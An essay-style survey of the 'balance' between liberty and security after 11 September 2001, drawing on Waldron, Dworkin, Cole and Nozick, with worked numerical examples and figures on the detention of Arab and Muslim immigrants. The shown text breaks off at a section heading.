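# Balancing Liberty Against Security: Who Gives Up What, and for Whom

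## What it means to balance liberty against security

Governments sometimes restrict what people may do, or set aside their legal protections, in order to prevent violence. Politicians, judges and scholars usually describe this as balancing liberty against security. On their account, a community gives up some freedom in return for some safety and has to find the right proportion. The description became very common after 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly three thousand people in the United States and many governments took wider powers of surveillance, detention and interrogation. Several legal philosophers and lawyers, including Jeremy Waldron, Ronald Dworkin and David Cole, object that it is misleading because the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain safety, and because a measure that reduces liberty also enlarges a power that officials can abuse.

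The balancing metaphor was in use before the attacks of September 2001. William Rehnquist, then chief justice of the United States, wrote in a 1998 book on civil liberties in wartime that in war the balance shifts "to some degree in favor of order". After the attacks the metaphor became widespread. On 13 September the writer Michael Ignatieff told readers of the *Financial Times* that America had to ask what balance it should keep between liberty and security. *Against a Crude Balance* (Wittes, 2011) collects this and many later examples, including some from people who wanted opposite policies. Alberto Gonzales, as White House counsel, defended "the balance struck by this Administration", while Russ Feingold complained that the administration had failed "to get the balance right". Feingold was the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's investigative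 powers. Barack Obama said at his inauguration that Americans could "reject as false the choice between our safety and our ideals", but four months later he presented his policy as a middle way between two kinds of absolutist. Wittes counts this as balancing under another name.

Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security?*, found the image of balancing liberty against security in parliamentary debates in Canada, Australia and the European Union as well as the United States. In the title of a 2006 review, the British government promised to rebalance criminal justice "in favour of the law-abiding majority". Waldron (2006), in *Safety and Security*, quotes a remark that the trade-off had by then "become a part of the drinking water in this country".

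### Scales, needle and price

People who speak of a balance may picture quite different things. The most literal picture is a pair of scales, with liberty in one pan and security in the other. Sanchez (2011), a writer on privacy, objects that balancing images make the relation zero-sum, so that if one side rises, the other must fall in exact proportion. That is true of the pans' heights but not of their contents, as Macdonald (2009) had already pointed out in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*. One can add to the security pan without taking anything out of the liberty pan.

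In Macdonald's example, one pan of the scales holds twelve units of liberty and the other twelve units of security, and each unit yields one unit of welfare. After an attack, people need more security to reach the same welfare, so each unit of security yields only half as much, and the security pan now weighs six against liberty's twelve. If the government swaps four units of liberty for four of security, the pans come level at eight each, but total welfare falls from eighteen to sixteen. If the goal is level pans, a measure that cut liberty from twelve units to six and security from twelve to eight would count as an improvement, because the gap between the pans would shrink from a third of the total weight to a fifth. A measure that added liberty without reducing security would count as a mistake. Macdonald concludes that the scales are useless as an aid to analysis. This is true if they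 are taken literally, but few people who talk of balance want level pans for their own sake. Most mean that each good should get its due weight. This requires a common unit for weighing the two goods, but it does not require that they conflict, and it does not specify whose liberty and security are being weighed.

Another picture of the balance is a needle moving along a line. The constitutional lawyer Philip Bobbitt, whom Wittes quotes, describes the state's power at one pole and the people's rights at the other, with the needle swinging toward the state in an emergency and back in quiet times. Nothing is weighed in this picture, so it needs no common unit, but conflict is certain because every movement toward one pole is a movement away from the other. The state holds the power and "the People" hold the rights, though the people appear as a single body with a single stock of rights. The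 picture also replaces security with the state's power, which is at best a means to security.

Bobbitt himself thinks this picture is radically incomplete, with good reason. The British had fewer rights in 1940 than in 1936 because their government had decided to fight Nazi Germany. In that picture, this is simply a loss. Bobbitt argues that their rights in 1940 should instead be compared with those they would have had that year if their government had let Hitler act unopposed.

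The third picture treats balancing as a purchase. Waldron, reviewing a book by Cole and Jules Lobel in The New York Review of Books, compares a law that makes people wear seat belts to buying more potatoes (safety) and less meat (liberty) after learning that meat costs more than expected. This picture depends on three assumptions that the other two can partly do without. The buyer must be able to compare the goods, or she could not tell a good price from a bad one. The goods must conflict, at least at the moment of purchase; defenders of trade-offs such as Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule claim this only for governments that have already made every improvement that sacrifices neither good. And the person who gives up liberty must be the one who gains safety, which is true of seat belt laws but not when officials detain members of a minority to protect everybody else.

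Writers switch from one image of balancing to another without noticing. Macdonald shows that the judge Richard Posner starts with a pair of scales and then describes a purchase. Posner places the balance where a slightly wider right would reduce public safety more than it increased personal liberty, and a slightly narrower right would reduce liberty more than it increased safety. This is how a buyer decides when to stop buying, and it doesn't require liberty and safety to be equal, as level scales would.

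### Liberty, civil liberties and security

What it means to balance liberty against security depends largely on what the two words cover. Philosophers have defined liberty fairly clearly. In the widest sense, it is the freedom to do as one likes without interference. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty to distinguish it from positive liberty, which is roughly the power to direct one's own life. An older distinction separates liberty from licence. John Locke held that people in a state of nature are free but still may not harm one another. Civil liberties are the narrower set of freedoms that law protects against the state, such as freedom from detention without trial. Even this term is used loosely. *Escaping Hobbes*, an essay by the human-rights lawyer Conor Gearty, mentions the habit of using it chiefly for the law on police powers. The difference between liberty and civil liberties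 matters when people talk of trading liberty for security. A seat-belt law restricts liberty but no civil liberty, so people's ready acceptance of seat belts is not evidence that they should accept detention without trial.

The concept of security is less developed than that of liberty. Waldron searched two leading journals of political philosophy and found seventy articles with "liberty" or "freedom" in the title, but none with "security". Scholars of international relations have written at length about national security, which concerns the integrity and power of the state, and collective security, which concerns relations among states. But a state can be strong while many of its citizens are in danger, sometimes from the state. Michaelsen quotes two broader definitions from political science: Arnold Wolfers's "the absence of threats to acquired values" (1952) and David Baldwin's "a low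 probability of damage to acquired values" (1997). Liberty is surely among the values people have acquired, so on either definition an arbitrary arrest is a loss of security.

In a later, shorter paper, *Safety and security*, Waldron starts with the narrowest conception of security, which he calls the pure safety conception. A person becomes more secure against attack when the probability of her death or injury goes down, and a population becomes more secure when this is true of many of its members. Waldron argues that the reasons people have for caring about safety also lead them to care about other things, which this conception leaves out, though he grants that it is tempting because terrorists inflict death and injury.

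Any security worth wanting includes being able to maintain a way of life. Someone is safe but not secure in this sense if she stays alive by spending much of her time in a sealed room, or if she keeps her daily routine but can no longer hope to study, raise a family or pursue a career.

Freedom from fear is another part of security, and it is harder to deal with because people's fear may not match their actual risk. Waldron imagines that many Americans in 2006 feared attack as much as people in Israel had reason to, and asks whether their government should have adopted measures fit for Israel in order to calm them. Refusing seems condescending to people whose fear is real, but agreeing may harm others. For example, the public might not be calmed by anything short of locking up all the young Muslim men in its cities. Waldron refuses to avoid the problem by defining security only in terms of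 objective danger: "We should not define our concepts just to avoid difficult questions." He would rather admit that the pursuit of security raises moral problems of its own than pretend that they all come from its conflict with liberty.

People also want assurance about the future. Someone who gets through a dangerous year unharmed by luck was safe, but could not have planned on it. Waldron borrows the point from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that property is worth little to an owner who cannot count on keeping it, because expectation joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. Safety works in the same way, since people cannot plan other activities around it unless they can count on it lasting.

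Once security includes assurance, it starts to look like a way of having other goods, including liberty. A person can be secure or insecure in the privacy of her home and in her religious freedom. Waldron thinks we can still weigh security against liberty even if one is a way of having the other, because a defender of trade-offs can restate the choice as one between assurance of safety and assurance of liberty. But people count on the police needing a warrant, and on a lawyer and an early hearing for anyone under arrest. A government that suspends these routines in an emergency disrupts part of the way of life it set out to protect, so the loss counts against security as well as liberty.

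### Franklin's sentence and Wittes's alternative

Opponents of new security powers often quote Benjamin Franklin, who wrote that people who surrender "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" are not entitled to either one. The sentence comes from a reply about a tax that the Pennsylvania Assembly sent to the colony's governor. WIST's *Those who would give up essential Liberty* (2004) dates the reply to 11 November 1755.

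The French and Indian War had reached the Pennsylvania frontier, and the elected Assembly wanted to pay for defence partly by taxing the lands of the colony's proprietors, the Penn family. Robert Hunter Morris, the governor the family had appointed, kept refusing. *Benjamin Franklin's Mission to London, 1757-1762* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2017) follows the quarrel through the autumn. In August Morris argued that the Assembly could not tax the proprietors because they had no vote in its elections. Three days later some of the proprietors' supporters offered to pay part of the assessment, but the Assembly turned them down. On 3 November Morris rejected another bill because it still did not exempt the proprietors' estates, even though the Assembly had accepted all his amendments.

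Wittes concludes that the essential liberty was a legislature's right to govern, and that the Assembly meant to use it to make the colony safer. He adds that "purchase" was probably literal, since the Penns later offered cash for the frontier if the Assembly conceded that it could not tax them. The dates fit this less neatly than he suggests. Morris announced the family's gift of £5,000 on 24 November, thirteen days after the Assembly's reply, though the supporters' offer in August would fit a literal reading. In a message of 25 November, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Message of the Pennsylvania Assembly*, the Assembly refused further amendments to a money bill because accepting them would mean "giving up their just Rights as Freeborn Subjects of England". The sentence as people use it today may still be true, but they can't cite Franklin as an authority for that meaning.

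Wittes proposes replacing the idea of balance with "hostile symbiosis", a phrase from older evolutionary biology for two organisms that need each other and can also harm each other. He argues that people without liberty will tend to lack security too, and that nobody has much liberty without basic security. Cole and the legal scholar Laura Donohue had already argued that some sacrifices of liberty don't improve safety and that others reduce it. Wittes agrees, but adds that some increases in the state's power also increase liberty. Donohue mentions one example in passing, which is that biometric records might clear a suspect by showing that he was nowhere near a robbery. Wittes's own example is surveillance that makes an online platform safe enough for the public to trade and talk on.

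Liberty does depend on security, but people on both sides have drawn too strong a conclusion from this. Michaelsen infers that the two cannot logically be balanced. Yet a household may need both potatoes and meat and still have to divide its budget between them. Philip Ruddock, then Australia's attorney-general, concluded instead that security comes first, because the enjoyment of civil liberties "rests upon the effectiveness of our anti-terrorism laws". Waldron answers this kind of argument by saying that if people value security only for the sake of their rights, it is perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights.

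### Waldron's four cautions

Much of this debate goes back to Waldron's 2003 essay "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance", now the second chapter of *Torture, terror, and trade-offs* (2010). Waldron gives four reasons for care before accepting any trade-off, but he does not rule out every one. He later wrote in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009) that the essay did not explicitly consider the possibility that people can enjoy no rights at all without security.

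The opening caution concerns consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Saying that liberty must shrink because danger has grown treats civil liberties as quantities that officials may adjust whenever the results would be better. Many people who believe in rights hold that rights matter most on exactly those occasions. Macdonald, who cites the essay here, accepts that one might reply that the potential victims of an attack have rights too, but points out that this does not resolve the difficulty, because it requires a theory of which right yields when two conflict, and talk of balance does not supply one.

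Waldron's next concern is distribution, because a few people may lose liberty while others gain safety. He then warns that a restriction on liberty usually gives officials a new power, which they may later use in ways nobody intended when the legislature granted it.

Waldron's remaining caution is to separate symbolic effects from real ones. After an attack people want their government to act, and a harsh measure may satisfy them without making another attack any less likely. The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls such measures "security theater". Even if freedom from fear is part of security, these measures do not provide the assurance Waldron had in mind when he wrote about fear three years later. He meant an assurance of safety that a person can build on, and a measure that leaves the danger unchanged gives her only the feeling of safety.

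## Whose liberty is given up for whose safety

Waldron's caution about distribution rests on the difference between intra-personal trade-offs, in which the same person loses liberty and gains safety, and inter-personal trade-offs, in which some people lose liberty or safety so that others may be safer.

Waldron uses everyday cases to explain the contrast. A seat belt law is intra-personal, because it restricts the same driver it makes safer. An airport search is slightly more complicated, because the danger comes from other people. Somebody in the line may be carrying a bomb and nobody knows who, so all the passengers take off their shoes and all get a safer flight. In Waldron's last case, a passenger makes a fuss after seeing some Muslim men pray before boarding, and the airline takes the men off the flight. The remaining passengers may be a little safer, or may only feel safer, but they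 have given up nothing. Waldron calls this "a game of majorities and minorities". The minority may lose safety as well as liberty, as when London police shot dead an innocent Brazilian electrician in 2005.

The distributive critique is the objection that talk of balance hides who loses and who gains, and so hides a question of justice. As an argument it runs like this:

1. An exchange of liberty for safety is fairly easy to justify when the people who give up the liberty are the people who gain the safety.
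2. Many security measures, including the harshest ones after September 2001, took liberty from a few people so that others might be safer.
3. A gain to some people does not by itself justify a loss that the state imposes on others, especially if they lose something they had a right to.
4. People who talk of balancing liberty against security speak of one community with one stock of each good, and so leave out who loses and who gains.

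Talk of balance hides the question of whether these measures are just, and nobody can answer that question by showing that the community as a whole gained more than it lost.

### When the same person pays and gains

Even a seat belt law can impose a trade that someone does not want. Waldron's driver accepts the law because she is convinced that it makes her safer, but another driver may hate seat belts and think the risk worth taking. She also loses some freedom and gains some safety, but somebody else made that choice for her. Few people mind this much when the freedom is as small as sitting unbelted. They would mind a permanent night curfew for the whole population, though there too the same people would lose freedom and gain safety. So the first premise holds only in a modest form. When the same people lose and gain, nobody can complain of having given up freedom for others, but the trade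 may still be a bad one.

Whether an airport search is an intra-personal trade-off depends on whom the guards search. If they search everyone, people who fly often lose more time than people who rarely fly, but they also get more protection. If the guards pick out passengers who look Arab, the trade-off becomes inter-personal, even if the written rule has not changed. David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about a proposed national identity card in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Trading Liberty for Security after September 11*. Everybody would have had to carry the card, but he expected the police to stop Arabs and Muslims far more often than others. Whether a trade-off is intra-personal is therefore a matter of degree, and it may depend on how a law is enforced as well as on its text.

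### Why a gain to others is not enough

The third premise comes from a work of political philosophy, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Waldron quotes at length. People sensibly accept burdens for the sake of a greater benefit in their own lives, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later or save money for old age. Nozick asked why a society should not likewise burden some of its members when others would gain more than those members lose. He answered that a society is not a person and has no life in which the benefit could make up for the burden: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Someone whom the state sacrifices for others has only one life and gets nothing back for the sacrifice.

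John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, disagreed with him about most questions of economic justice but agreed about this. He objected that people who judge policies by total welfare fail to take seriously "the plurality and distinctness of individuals". Philosophers call the shared principle the separateness of persons. It holds that one person's gain does not cancel another person's loss, although a gain may cancel a loss within a single life. Waldron had thought the matter settled since the 1970s, and was dismayed when colleagues wrote about anti-terrorist measures after 2001 as if it had never come up.

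The principle must allow some people to lose for the benefit of others. Waldron points out that governments often build highways that bring customers to some restaurants and ruin others on the old road. But he argues that more is at stake when a government detains people without trial or spies on them, because it is often taking away something the law had treated as a right. A right guarantees an individual or a minority a limit on how much others may ask of them. If officials may set it aside whenever other people would gain enough, it protects nobody in the cases it was meant for.

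Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify redrawing some rights, though he excludes the ban on torture, which lawmakers made absolute because they foresaw that frightened people would want exceptions. The critique therefore needs a theory of which liberties are rights, and the separateness of persons does not provide one. Rawls had such a theory, in which a government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself. Applying it to a security measure means deciding when greater safety counts as a gain in liberty.

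A harder objection is that the victims of an attack are separate persons too. If officials release a man who then kills twenty people, nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick's answer relies on the difference between using people and failing to protect them. A government that jails an innocent man uses him to benefit others, but one that leaves him free has not used the people somebody else later kills. This will not persuade readers who think a government is as responsible for deaths it could have prevented as for harm it does itself.

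Ronald Dworkin's argument doesn't require such a sharp line. In "Terror & the Attack on Civil Liberties", which The New York Review of Books published in November 2003, he started from the principle, which he called shared humanity, that each person's life matters in itself and as much as anyone else's. He allowed that a government has a special responsibility for its own citizens and may use violence in self-defence, but he argued that the harm it deliberately inflicts must be comparable to the harm it prevents. He accused the Bush administration of imposing grave harm for "speculative, marginal, or remote benefits". One of his examples was Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen in a military prison. Officials said the Northern Alliance had captured Hamdi fighting for the Taliban, but they refused to produce evidence of this, arguing that preparing the records would take time and money away from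 other counterterrorism work.

Dworkin saw that punishment and war might be counterexamples. A state that jails a burglar harms him to make everyone else slightly safer, and soldiers kill enemy soldiers who have committed no crime. He replied that both practices have rules that show concern for the people harmed. Criminal courts punish people who have broken the law, after procedures meant to protect the innocent. They do not jail people merely because they seem more likely than average to offend, though that might well make everyone else safer. In war, soldiers may not target civilians or force prisoners to give information, even when doing so would save some of their own side. Dworkin therefore permits some inter-personal trade-offs, but not those that treat the losers' lives as worthless, which is a weaker claim than Nozick's and easier to believe.

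Trials still pose a difficulty, because every system of criminal justice convicts some innocent people, who lose their liberty for the safety of others just as an innocent detainee does. Dworkin had addressed this in an earlier essay, "The Threat to Patriotism", in The New York Review of Books of February 2002. He granted that the rights of the accused had developed piecemeal, and that other democracies with fair courts manage without juries. But he argued that if a nation regards certain protections as the minimum for anyone accused of a serious crime, it must give them to everyone so accused. American courts protect accused murderers no less than accused embezzlers, although murderers are more dangerous. Convicting an innocent person is at least as unjust when the charge is graver.

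This argument rules out a lower standard for one class of suspects, but it does not determine how high the common standard should be. A government could satisfy it by reducing protection for every suspect, including citizens. Citizens would then be risking their own liberty as well as other people's.

### Five hundred in jail or a million in a queue

Suppose a country of one million people can prevent the same attacks in either of two ways. It can jail 500 people for a year, which takes away 4.38 million hours of liberty (500 people times 8,760 hours). Or it can make every resident queue at checkpoints for 4.38 hours over the year, about five minutes a week, which takes away the same total. If officials weigh only the total loss of liberty against the total gain in safety, they have no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

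Nearly everyone would prefer the queue. Each prisoner loses 2,000 times as much time as each person in the queue, while the other 999,500 residents get their safety without giving up anything. Unlike someone who spends five minutes in a queue, a person who spends a year in jail can also lose her job and her home.

Someone who adds up burdens across people can correct for this by counting an hour in jail as, say, ten hours in a queue. The queue that matches the jail plan is then 43.8 hours long instead of 4.38. This is an improvement, but it doesn't answer Nozick's objection, because whatever weight one chooses, some length of queue will have the same total burden, and no one person ever bears that total.

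How the government picks the 500 also matters. If it drew their names by lot from the whole population, each resident would face a 1 in 2,000 chance of a year in jail and an expected loss of 4.38 hours, the same as in the queue. If it took all 500 from a minority of 20,000 people, each member of the minority would face a 1 in 40 chance and an expected loss of 219 hours, and everyone else would face none. The total is 4.38 million hours in both cases. People who support the second policy might well oppose the lottery, and if so, they are not willing to accept for themselves a loss that they think the community should accept.

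The example also shows why the total loss must matter to some degree. A government that cared only about minimizing the largest loss to any one person would make a million people queue for 8,759 hours each rather than jail 500 people for 8,760 hours each. The separateness of persons requires a reason, besides the total, for imposing the loss on these particular people, but no sensible version of it requires the government to choose the queues.

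One possible reason is that the 500 are dangerous. Assume, for illustration, that each dangerous person would cause two deaths on average if left free for the year, and that the rest would harm nobody.

| Dangerous people among the 500 | Deaths prevented | Harmless people jailed for a year | Years in jail for harmless people per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 450 | 4.5 |
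| 5 | 10 | 495 | 49.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | no deaths prevented |

If all 500 are dangerous and a fair trial has shown that each of them committed a crime, this is ordinary punishment. If none of them is dangerous, the country has given up liberty without gaining any safety, and people who judge by totals will object as strongly as people who believe in rights.

The two camps disagree about the cases in between. Suppose that each victim would have lived another forty years, and that a year in jail is as bad as a year of life lost. Jailing each dangerous person then saves eighty years of life, while jailing the whole group means a total of 500 years in jail. Jailing six dangerous people would save 480 years, and jailing seven would save 560. On totals alone, the government should jail the whole group once seven of them are dangerous, even though the other 493 have done nothing and never would.

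Dworkin would plainly see this as treating some lives as expendable. The case with 50 dangerous people is harder for him. Each resident's risk of death falls by only 1 in 10,000, which looks marginal beside a year in jail for 450 harmless people. But the same policy saves 100 lives, which seems a substantial benefit. Both descriptions are accurate, and Dworkin's test of comparable harm doesn't determine which to use.

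Officials also do not know how many of the 500 are dangerous until they examine each case. A government that jails people without hearings because of the group they belong to may have no idea which row of the table applies.

### Who lost liberty after 2001

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from Cole, who published the essay "Their Liberties, Our Security" in the *Boston Review* at the end of 2002. Waldron, writing later in *The New York Review of Books*, credits him with rejecting very early the idea that all Americans were giving up some freedom to make all Americans safer. The Justice Department had detained young Arab and Muslim men who were not citizens, and a new regulation gave it more time to hold and question them before it had to charge or release them. Cole wrote that citizens could support this and "have our security and our liberty, too".

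In *Enemy Aliens and American Freedoms*, a lecture on his book *Enemy Aliens*, Cole (2004) described how the detentions worked. An anonymous caller might tell the FBI that too many Middle Eastern men were working at a convenience store, and agents would go and arrest them. If the agents could not rule out a link with terrorism, they treated the men as suspects. Many of the men had broken immigration rules and offered to leave the country, which would normally have ended the case. But under a "hold until cleared" policy, officials kept them in jail until the FBI was satisfied that they were innocent, which took three months on average and up to about 260 days. When an immigration judge ordered a release for lack of evidence, the government's lawyer could keep the man in jail simply by filing an appeal.

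Dworkin describes the case of Ali al-Maqtari, a Muslim visitor who spent eight weeks in jail under harsh conditions. Agents apparently arrested him because his wife wore a headdress, the couple spoke French to each other, and both carried box-cutters, which they used at work.

Published counts vary because they measure different things. *Stories about Immigrant Detentions*, from the civil liberties organisation ACLU, puts the Justice Department's count at 1,147 people by early November 2001, when the department stopped publishing a total; Cole gives 1,182. The ACLU also reports that the government held 762 noncitizens for the FBI's terrorism investigation in the eleven months after the attacks. In 2002 Cole estimated that the government had detained between 1,500 and 2,000 people, nearly all of them immigrants, and had charged none of them with taking part in the attacks. By 2004 he had added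 up partial figures that officials had given Congress about several programmes, and reached a total of more than 5,000 foreign nationals detained. Prosecutors had charged three of them with a terrorist crime, and courts had acquitted two and convicted one.

That conviction did not last. In *How Not to Fight Terrorism*, published in *The Washington Post*, Cole (2006) reported that none of the 5,000 then stood convicted of a terrorist offence. He added that the government had called in 8,000 young men for FBI interviews and made 80,000 people register with the immigration authorities, which fingerprinted and photographed them. None of these 88,000 people had a terrorism conviction either.

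Other organisations' figures confirm that officials aimed these programmes narrowly. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the FBI sent its interview notices to Middle Eastern or Muslim men aged 18 to 33 who were in the country as temporary visitors. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights reported that the registration programme covered nationals of 25 mostly Arab and Muslim countries until it ended in April 2003. Human Rights Watch counted 248 Pakistanis, 100 Egyptians and 52 Turks on a Justice Department list of immigration detainees of "special interest".

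These numbers show that the burdens were unequal, but they combine very different losses. A man who spent half a day registering lost about as much time as each resident in the imaginary queue, and his complaint is that other people did not have to register. A man who spent eight months in jail after agreeing to leave the country has a much more serious complaint.

The lack of convictions is weaker evidence about safety than about fairness, because prosecutors may fail to prove a case against a dangerous man, and officials may have deported somebody who would have joined a plot. It matters more that the FBI itself had cleared most of the detainees of any link with terrorism, as Cole reported in 2002. Juliette Kayyem, a security scholar who replied to him in the *Boston Review*, thought that many people would on a bad day trade someone else's rights for security. But in *More Security?* (2002),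 she denied that Americans were getting much security in return. They were safer, she wrote, "despite and not because of" many domestic law enforcement efforts. Defenders of the Bush administration could answer that no major attack had followed, and Waldron agreed that everyone in the debate had to reckon with this, but one would also expect no major attack if there had been few serious plots to stop.

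British figures suggest that a government can choose its suspects more accurately. Zedner (2014), in *Terrorizing Criminal Law*, notes that since September 2001 the British authorities had arrested 1,963 people for terrorism offences, and 246 people had been convicted of terrorism-related ones. That is about one conviction for every eight arrests, or 63 in a group of 500. By Cole's 2004 figures, the American programme produced one conviction from more than 5,000 detentions, which is less than a tenth of a person in 500. The comparison is rough, since an arrest may last only hours and a conviction doesn't reliably show that someone is dangerous. But it suggests that the American programme belongs near the bottom of the table, where even someone who cares only about totals should reject it.

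### Noncitizens, Muslims and the people who vote

Some unequal treatment was inevitable, given who belonged to al-Qaeda. Cole readily accepts that many of its members were Arab and Muslim foreign nationals, and he does not consider it bigotry to say so. He thinks it is wrong to deny basic rights to everyone in such a group. The American Constitution reserves a few rights, such as voting, for citizens, but it grants due process and freedom of speech to noncitizens too. An investigator who looks first at people with links to al-Qaeda's recruits treats them unequally in one sense, but she can still give each of them a lawyer and a prompt hearing.

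Cole argues that the inequality arises because foreign nationals cannot vote, so a politician can take away their liberty and promise voters safety without restricting the voters' own liberty. He finds the same pattern after a series of bombings in 1919, when the government rounded up foreign radicals in the Palmer Raids. Louis Post, the acting labour secretary who overturned more than a thousand of the resulting deportation orders, wrote that the public's delirium had taken "the course of least resistance". The government could legally deport foreigners for belonging to the Communist Party, but no law then made membership a crime for citizens.

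In November 2001 President Bush limited his new military tribunals to noncitizens, though the Supreme Court had upheld their use against citizens in the Second World War. Such a distinction between citizens and noncitizens is hard to explain by danger alone, as Britain's highest court found in 2004 when it ruled against a power to detain only foreign terrorism suspects.

Religion may matter more than citizenship in determining who gives up liberty. Dworkin wrote that hardly any American who was not a Muslim and had no Muslim connections ran any risk of ending up in a military jail as an enemy combatant. On that account, a Muslim citizen had more to fear than a Canadian Lutheran. The immigration scholar Hiroshi Motomura shared Cole's worries about the detentions but found his arguments only mildly persuasive. In *Widening Circle*, he feared that they would reinforce an approach that fails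 the people Cole wanted to protect. The distributive critique applies whether the line is religion or citizenship, since it requires only that a few people lose and many gain, but the remedy depends on which line matters. A law that gave foreigners the same rights as citizens would do little for a Muslim citizen whom the police stop because of his religion.

Cole also appealed to the majority's self-interest. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a government will sooner or later do to citizens what it does to foreigners, and that the detentions of Hamdi and of José Padilla, another American, had already shown this. If he is right, the majority will eventually give up some of its own liberty too, and the trade-off is less one-sided than it looks. But this argument is separate from the one about justice. Even if officials could guarantee that they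 would never treat citizens this way, so that the majority gave up less for its safety, detaining innocent foreigners would be just as unfair to them.

### Measures that fell on everyone

The distributive critique does not apply to some of the measures taken after 2001. Stronger cockpit doors protected all passengers without restricting anyone's liberty. So far as guards searched people equally, airport searches took a little of everyone's time and made everyone's flight safer. Cole lists three other proposals that would have burdened the whole population: the national identity card; Operation TIPS, under which the Justice Department hoped to recruit eleven million people to report suspicious activity; and Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search everybody's computer records for patterns of terrorist activity. All three failed. The House bill on the new Homeland Security department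 barred the card and TIPS at the insistence of the Republican Dick Armey, and Congress ended the Pentagon plan in 2003.

Cole concludes that politicians strike a better balance when everyone has an interest on both sides. He proposes that Americans impose on foreigners "only those burdens that we are willing to bear ourselves". The striking contrast between these proposals and the detentions doesn't prove that the majority judged correctly when its own privacy was at stake, since voters may reject a useful measure because it annoys them. Congress also allowed some measures that could affect citizens. The Patriot Act let the government search anyone's home without telling them, and demand records from libraries and bookshops.

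Dworkin thought that almost no citizens would have their houses secretly searched, even though those powers appear to apply to everyone. A weakness in Cole's test is that people can easily say they are willing to bear a burden they never expect to feel.

Data searches raise the same problem. After the Pentagon plan ended, officials kept mining records by other means, including an interstate system called MATRIX. According to an essay on data mining in The New York Review of Books, the private firm that ran MATRIX had earlier compiled a "terrorist index" of 120,000 people, using age, gender, ethnicity and credit history among other factors. A search like this may cover everyone's records, but only the people it lists have reason to expect a visit from the police, and they may be listed partly because of their ethnicity. Whether such a search affects everyone depends on whether one counts the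 loss of privacy or what officials do afterwards.

### Whether talk of balance hides the losers

Even Feingold accepted that the country needed a new balance between liberty and security. Dworkin explains that the metaphor matters because people who speak of a balance suggest that Americans must decide what mixture of security and freedom they want for themselves, much as they might decide how many roads to build. That choice would be easy, he writes, because most citizens lose almost nothing when the government uses these measures against people it suspects of terrorism. Self-interest would justify their approval of nearly all the measures. Macdonald adds that the people who lose liberty are few and likely to belong to ethnic minorities, and that the public tends to presume them guilty. An appeal to the community's interests is therefore unlikely to remind people of these losses.

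The balance metaphor makes this mistake easy but not inevitable. Cole uses the word "balance" freely and says that some loss of liberty might well be worth the security it brings. Waldron keeps the word too. In a passage that Zedner quotes, he writes that the balance is less like one between two things everybody likes than one between "the interests of a dissident individual or minority" and those of the community as a whole. Officials who described it this way would still have to weigh these interests, but they would also have to identify the minority and say what they were asking of it.

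So the fourth premise is true of how people usually use the metaphor, but not of every possible use. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who look for the policy with the greatest joint benefit from liberty and security, can reply that they already include the minority's losses in the sum. That answers the charge that they leave the losers out, but not Nozick's objection to treating the sum as decisive.

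The way a government describes its choice also affects what it does next. Dworkin distinguishes two conclusions a government might draw from a grave threat. It might decide that weaker protections for anyone suspected of terrorism are fair, because the danger has changed what fairness requires, or that they are unfair but necessary to prevent a disaster. He thought the second conclusion could be right if terrorists were able to get nuclear or biological weapons. A government that drew it would owe the people it wronged as much individual consideration as safety allowed. It would have to show, so far as practicable, that it needed to treat each suspect this way, and do what it could to reduce the harm to him. A government that believes it has merely struck a new balance sees no injustice, so it has no reason to justify each case or reduce the harm.

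## Whether safety is a good that everyone shares

One reply to the distributive critique is that the people who lose liberty become safer too. If the police stop a bomber, they protect everyone who might have been on the train, including people they searched or detained. On this view, security is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. The people who lose liberty would then always get something in return, and detention without trial would to some extent protect the people it restricts, as a seat belt law does.

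### A nation that nobody attacks

The economist Mancur Olson made the standard argument that everyone shares safety in *The Logic of Collective Action*, while explaining why governments have to tax people rather than rely on voluntary contributions. Defence, policing and the courts, he wrote, "go to everyone or practically everyone in the nation". An army that keeps invaders out protects the tax dodger's house as well as the taxpayer's, without making the taxpayer's any less safe.

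Waldron quotes this passage and calls the economists' description "a bit of a cheat". All residents share the benefit of belonging to a nation that its enemies do not attack, but only by definition, because nobody can belong to such a nation more than anyone else does. Some residents may still be less safe than others. In the same way, everybody in a city shares its low murder rate, even the people on the one street where most of the murders happen. Olson's point about taxation still holds, because a government that cannot withhold protection from tax dodgers must tax them. But it can still protect one district better than another.

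Waldron gives several reasons why safety is unequal in practice. Some people, such as poor people in Israel who had to travel by bus when terrorists were attacking buses, cannot avoid danger. Richer people can often pay to avoid it. *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, a study using economic models, gives the example of a company that moves its office to the suburbs, which also changes the safety of those who remain. Officials may guard against some threats and neglect others, and when money is short, communities compete for protection. Officials may also endanger some people while protecting the rest.

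Waldron grants that some counter-terrorism comes close to being a public good. If a few terrorists plan to attack large crowds, breaking up one cell protects many people at once. The argument would be even stronger for a threat that endangered everyone, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.

But even a benefit that everyone shares equally may be far too small to compensate the people who are harmed to provide it. In the earlier example, a country of one million people jailed 450 harmless people for a year along with 50 dangerous ones, and each resident's risk of death fell by 1 in 10,000. Suppose that the prisoners get this benefit too, and that each has forty years left to live. Reducing the risk of losing forty years by 1 in 10,000 is worth about a day and a half of life. If a year in jail is as bad as losing a year of life, a harmless prisoner loses 365 days and gains one and a half, while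 people outside jail gain the same day and a half and lose nothing. The public-good reply is correct that the prisoner gains something, but the trade-off is still almost entirely inter-personal.

### Four ways to compare

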